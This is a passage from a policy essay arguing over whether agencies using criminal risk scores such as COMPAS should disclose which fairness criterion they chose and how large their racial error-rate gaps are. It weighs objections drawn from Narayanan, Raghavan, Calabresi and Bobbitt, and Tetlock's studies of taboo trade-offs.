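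One objection, based on the mathematics, is that the disclosure would be uninformative. Raghavan concludes that anyone who uses the standard measures to detect problems will find one in every algorithm. If every deployer must print the same sentence regardless of what it has done, readers have no reason to worry about one score more than another.

That would be true of a disclosure without numbers. Neither of San Francisco's two scales has exactly equal false positive rates for Black and white people, but the gap is 13 points on one and one point on the other. Readers can learn from the size and direction of a gap even if they knew in advance that there would be one. Raghavan himself thinks fairness measures can help detect egregious unfairness, though none can certify a score as fair.

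The worry does affect which criteria a deployer should report. Any long enough list will include a criterion that the score fails, so a deployer could satisfy a loosely written duty by reporting a trivial failure and leaving out a serious one. A regulator could prevent this by fixing a short list, such as both error rates and the share of each label that proves right. Deployers could also announce in advance how large a gap they will tolerate, so that readers could see when a score exceeded it. Wu and colleagues propose something similar for developers, who would minimise a weighted total of errors while keeping the gap in false negative rates within a small tolerance. They argue that this makes the ethical choice of how much weight to give each error explicit.

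### The comparison with judges

Judges don't publish their false positive rates, and the theorems apply to them too. If agencies must report the errors of software but not those of people, some may drop the software to avoid embarrassment. Defendants would then face decisions whose errors nobody has measured, which might be worse. Flores and colleagues feared that ProPublica's article would have this effect.

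Consistency also allows the opposite conclusion, that agencies should measure both human decisions and risk scores. Amsterdam tested its caseworkers along with its model and found bias in both. Judges' bail decisions are harder to test, because their false positives are people detained needlessly, and no one can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Scores are easier to test, because judges release some people with high scores, and their outcomes can be observed. Narayanan argues more generally that bias in a centralised, automated system is relatively straightforward to quantify, while traditional decision-making is scattered and hard to observe. An agency that uses one cutoff for thousands of people can count its errors easily, so it has less excuse for not counting them.

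Judges also answer for their decisions in other ways. They hear the defendant, usually give reasons, and can be overruled on appeal. This does not show that their decisions are less biased, but it gives the defendant a basis for challenging them, which a risk score alone does not.

The objection does reveal a gap in any disclosure that covers only the score. Narayanan cites research on Kentucky, where introducing risk assessment benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. Judges in mostly white rural counties had relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas, and the researchers did not attribute the disparity to the score being more biased than judges. Error rates for the score alone would not have revealed this difference between judges.

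### Lending respectability to a bad tool

Some critics of risk scores would oppose a disclosure because it might protect a tool that nobody should use. Narayanan gives the example of hiring software, and suspects that many such tools are elaborate random number generators. Vendors have gained good publicity from bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent auditors test whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested Retorio, a program that assesses video interviews, digitally adding a bookshelf or a pair of glasses to a video made its score much higher.

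A county could truthfully report equal error rates across races for a label that carries no information about risk. If it labelled 40% of defendants higher risk by lottery, the false positive rate would be about 40% and the false negative rate about 60% for every race.

The county would reveal more if it also published rearrest rates for both labels. With Broward's base rates, police would rearrest about 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants, whichever label they received. Readers could see from these rates that the tool was useless, which they could not learn from a certificate marked "passed".

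The deeper part of the objection concerns tools that do work. Narayanan asks us to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. One could still object to jailing people for crimes they have not committed, or to giving them no effective way to challenge a prediction. A disclosure that concentrates on gaps between groups might make these objections seem less important. Green would agree. Narayanan calls fairness fixes a "bandage for a bandage" in cases where the algorithm itself distracts from a broken institution.

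He is more cautious about whether such fixes do harm. Many scholars claim that small improvements delay deeper reform, but he says this is hard to test and that it is unclear whether the push for fairness makes things worse or merely achieves little. There is some evidence that opponents of a tool can use its failures against it. Raghavan describes a brief to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court in which Richardson and colleagues argued against risk assessment in Philadelphia's bail system, partly because no technical method can reconcile the competing measures of racial fairness. Amsterdam's figures helped to end its pilot. On balance, the danger of false respectability is a reason to forbid deployers from presenting a disclosure as approval of the score, but a weak reason to keep the figures from people who want to abolish the score.

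### How the public reads claims about fairness

Even an accurate disclosure can mislead people who do not understand it. Reporters and specialists have confused the denominators of error rates, and ordinary readers will too. Error rates can also change when the treatment of each individual has not. For example, a county might label anyone whose risk of rearrest is above 50% as higher risk. One year it scores 100 people at 20% and 50 people at 60%, all correctly. Of these 150 people, 100 are not rearrested, and 20 of those have the higher-risk label, so the false positive rate is 20%. The next year the county scores 100 people at 20% and 100 people at 60%. Now 40 of the 120 people who are not rearrested have the label, so the rate rises to 33%. A newspaper could report that the county had become harsher, although the county applied the same cutoff to the same kinds of people.

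Raghavan attributes the general argument to Corbett-Davies and Goel, who consider error rates a poor sign of unfairness because people far from the cutoff affect them. Deployers can address this in practice by printing the base rates next to the error rates in a disclosure, so that readers can see when the population has changed. But this makes the document longer, so fewer people will read it.

Experiments on lay judgement give some idea of how readers might judge what such a document tells them. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 people in the United States between April and August 2025, using Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online studies. They randomly assigned each person a scenario about prison sentences, mortgages, job applications or medical insurance, then presented a series of trade-offs. The trade-off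 between fairness and accuracy had four options, none of them neutral. These ranged from a system that strongly favoured one group but otherwise gave correct results to one that favoured nobody but gave highly incorrect results.

| Scenario | Chose one of the two more accurate options | Chose the most accurate, most biased option |
|---|---|---|
| Prison sentences | 80% | 45% |
| Medical insurance | 78% | 45% |
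| Mortgages | 75% | 43% |
| Job applications | 68% | 37% |

The differences between the four scenarios were not statistically significant. In their written answers, many participants treated accuracy as part of fairness. One wrote that if results are "in any way incorrect, that is unfair all around". Others accepted some favouritism because everyone else would at least get a correct result.

This is not clear evidence of public support for Northpointe, because the experiment offered a different choice from the one in Broward. Participants could remove bias only by accepting highly incorrect results. In Broward, equalising error rates would have barely reduced accuracy, but it would have meant giving up predictive parity, which the experiment did not mention. The experiment also represented bias as favouring people with brown hair, and few people associate hair colour with a history of oppression.

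The wording probably also mattered. Bosri and colleagues chose the word "favoring" to avoid pushing people towards the socially approved answer. One participant explained that "favoring one group is better than marginalizing the group". When only two groups are compared, favoring one can be the same as marginalizing the other. A county could write that its score gives white defendants the benefit of the doubt more often, or that it wrongly flags Black defendants more often, and the first version would probably cause less offence. A disclosure that puts the rates for both groups side by side leaves less room for such selective wording.

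The overall percentages also don't show what people in a disadvantaged group would choose. About 43% of participants said they belonged to a minority, and this group found automated decisions in the prison scenario less acceptable than other participants did, before anyone had mentioned a trade-off. Participants overall preferred human decision-makers in every scenario except insurance. For prison sentences, 46% found a human decision at least somewhat acceptable, compared with 33% for an automated one. This preference may help explain why people demand more disclosure from software than from judges, but it doesn't justify the difference.

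Earlier studies differ on what lay people want. Bosri and colleagues, who reviewed this work, report that people disagree about which fairness measure is appropriate, tend to put accuracy first when the stakes are high, as in medicine, and prefer predictive parity when a decision involves sensitive characteristics. The last finding favours Northpointe's criterion more directly than the new experiment does.

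None of these experiments tested a criterion disclosure, in which people read that a score fails equal error rates, see by how much, and judge the deployer's reason. Wu and colleagues assert that people will trust an organisation more if it is open about its intentions and methods, but offer no data. A direct test would give some people only an accuracy figure and others the full disclosure, then ask both groups how the score affects each race. It should include defence lawyers and judges, who would use the disclosure most, and measure understanding separately from trust, because a disclosure can succeed by lowering trust in a bad score.

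The risk that people will misread a disclosure is a reason to test its wording before making it compulsory. People already misread the accuracy figures that deployers publish, so this risk is not a reason to prefer those figures. If many readers believe that an accurate system is fair, a claim of equal accuracy will mislead more of them than the deployer may expect.

### The case for leaving tragic choices implicit

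The most serious argument against a duty to disclose comes from outside the debate about algorithms. In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt examined how societies allocate scarce goods such as medical treatments. According to a Kirkus review published that year, the book considers markets, political bodies, lotteries and custom, and finds each of them untenable on its own. Societies mix the methods and move between them in cycles. A method prevails until people object that it violates some value, a reform follows, and later people object to the reform.

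Their account suggests a reason not to state such choices openly. A market in transplants conflicts with the belief that a poor patient's life is worth as much as a rich one's, and a committee that picks recipients by merit conflicts with the belief that all lives have equal worth. A government that announces its rule tells the people who lose that it has decided to let them lose. This can hurt them beyond the loss itself and weaken a value that everyone would like to keep. If the choice stays implicit, the scarcity is no worse and the society can go on affirming that every life counts equally.

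Medicine has long worked partly this way. Mechanic's *Professional Judgment and the Rationing of Medical Care* distinguishes explicit rationing, such as administrative limits on which services an insurer will pay for, from implicit rationing, in which doctors use their judgment within a fixed budget. Mechanic sees advantages and drawbacks in both. Under implicit rationing, a doctor with too few beds can weigh each patient's circumstances without declaring that people over 80 come last.

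The same reasoning applies to Broward. Suppose the county announced that it knowingly accepts a false positive rate for Black defendants almost twice the rate for white defendants. The announcement would not change the risk that a Black resident who has never been arrested will be wrongly labelled, but he might take it to mean that the county considers mistakes about people like him more tolerable. He might feel insulted and trust the courts less, even if the county had the best available score and a defensible reason.

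Psychological experiments confirm that people react strongly to some stated trade-offs. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied sacred values, which a community treats as too important to weigh against ordinary ones. In their theory, weighing a sacred value against money damages that value. They call such a comparison a taboo trade-off, and a choice between two sacred values a tragic trade-off.

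In one experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million either on a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or on better equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver. Some participants read that he found the decision easy and made it quickly, and others read that he found it very difficult and thought for a long time. They then rated his decision and their feelings about it, and the researchers combined these ratings into an outrage scale from 1 to 7.

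| Average outrage at the director | Quick, easy decision | Long, difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| Child or money (taboo) | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Child or child (tragic) | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Long deliberation made people angrier about the taboo trade-off but less angry about the tragic one. Even when the director chose to save Johnny over the money, people thought worse of him if he had taken a long time to decide. An official who shows the public how carefully he weighed a life against a budget may therefore harm himself more than one who says nothing.

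Two further experiments are closer to risk scores because they concern what the researchers call forbidden base rates, statistics that a careful forecaster would use but that deeply offend a political or religious community. In the first, 199 students read about an insurance executive and six towns. In three of the towns, 10% of houses suffered fire or burglary each year, compared with less than 1% in the others. Some students also read that 85% of the people in the high-risk towns were Black. The researchers used a questionnaire to identify racial liberals. Those who read about the towns' racial makeup averaged 6.6 on a nine-point scale of support for charging every town the same price, while the next highest group average was 4.9. These racial liberals considered it wrong to use the statistics even if they were true, though they did not dispute them more than other students did.

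In the second, 330 people played insurance agents and set a price for a homeowner in a high-risk part of Columbus, Ohio. To make a fair profit, the company needed to charge either $1,000 there and $100 in the safest area, or $430 to everyone. Some participants then learned that 70% of residents in the high-risk area were Black, compared with 10% in the safest. Among these participants, 27 of 52 racial liberals lowered their price, as did 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives. Eleven people raised it, nine of them conservatives.

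### Whether the case for silence applies to risk scores

These experiments show that stating a trade-off can provoke anger, and that information about race changes what people think a company may do. They do not show that the anger is mistaken or that hiding trade-offs leads to better decisions. The participants were judging or imagining someone else's choice, and nobody asked the people in the high-risk towns whether they wanted to know how the company set their premiums.

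The public's reaction to a criterion disclosure depends on the kind of trade-off it reveals. A county that accepts some needless detention to prevent violent crime is weighing liberty against safety, which most people would regard as a tragic choice. If the hospital experiment carries over, the public should be more forgiving when there is evidence that the county thought long and hard about it. A county that kept a poor score because a better one would cost more can expect outrage, because it is weighing liberty against money. There seems to be little reason for the law to protect it from that outrage.

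Deployers would then be tempted to describe the second kind of choice as the first. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people outraged by a taboo trade-off often acquiesce when someone presents it as routine or tragic. A county could cite liberty and public safety when its real reason was the price of a new contract. This makes the stated reason in a disclosure less useful. Readers can check it only against facts, such as the alternatives the county considered, what they would have cost and what errors they would have produced.

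The insurance experiments raise a harder problem, because an honest disclosure for Broward has to include the base rates. Some readers will reject any explanation that relies on a racial statistic, and a few may use the statistic against Black defendants. But the Columbus experiment can also be read in favour of disclosure, since participants reconsidered the price they had set after learning whom it burdened. Whether they were right is debatable, because a single price of $430 would charge people in the safest area more than four times what their risk required. Having both sets of figures at least let them weigh this trade-off, which they had not known existed.

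Risk scores also differ from medical rationing because a doctor who decides case by case may have no rule to disclose. Narayanan draws on a 1959 paper by Charles Lindblom, who observed that administrators rarely settle their values in advance and discover them only by choosing between particular policies. Traditional agencies can therefore leave their values unstated, but Narayanan points out that developers need explicit goals before they can build software. Once a county has set a cutoff of 5, it has chosen a rule with measurable error rates for each race. If the county keeps quiet, the choice is still explicit, but the people who made it, or could look up its effects, know more than the people who bear the errors.

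Lindblom's observation also helps with writing disclosures. If people cannot rank values such as liberty and safety in the abstract, a county will learn little by asking residents whether they prefer calibration or equal error rates. It could show them how cutoffs of 5 and 8 would affect each group and ask which they would accept. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson used a similar approach to put a value on liberty, asking people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. According to Narayanan, they concluded from the answers that even short detention does grave harm, and that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. This trade-off seems as hard to discuss openly as any in *Tragic Choices*, but stating it led to a serious argument about whom courts should detain.

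Organ transplants, the standard example of a tragic choice, provide evidence for disclosure, because patients who would have objected to a change in how organs were allocated had no occasion to do so. Narayanan and his colleagues studied the shift to algorithms in organ allocation. People may care both about saving as many years of life as possible and about which patients most deserve an organ. The algorithms gave priority to saving years of life, and Narayanan writes that this large change in medical ethics seems to have happened without much public awareness or debate.

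Deployers also can't count on keeping a gap secret, as ProPublica's reporting on Broward showed. Residents who learn of a gap from a newspaper may feel insulted by it and suspect that the deployer hid it.

The case for silence holds in part, because a judge who weighs many facts without a score should not have to invent a ratio of needless detentions to prevented crimes. But when an agency applies a fixed cutoff to thousands of people, Calabresi and Bobbitt's own account of how societies cope points towards disclosure. Kirkus Reviews describes their account as a cycle in which reform begins when people see that an accepted method violates something they value. People are unlikely to start that reform if they cannot see what the method does to them.
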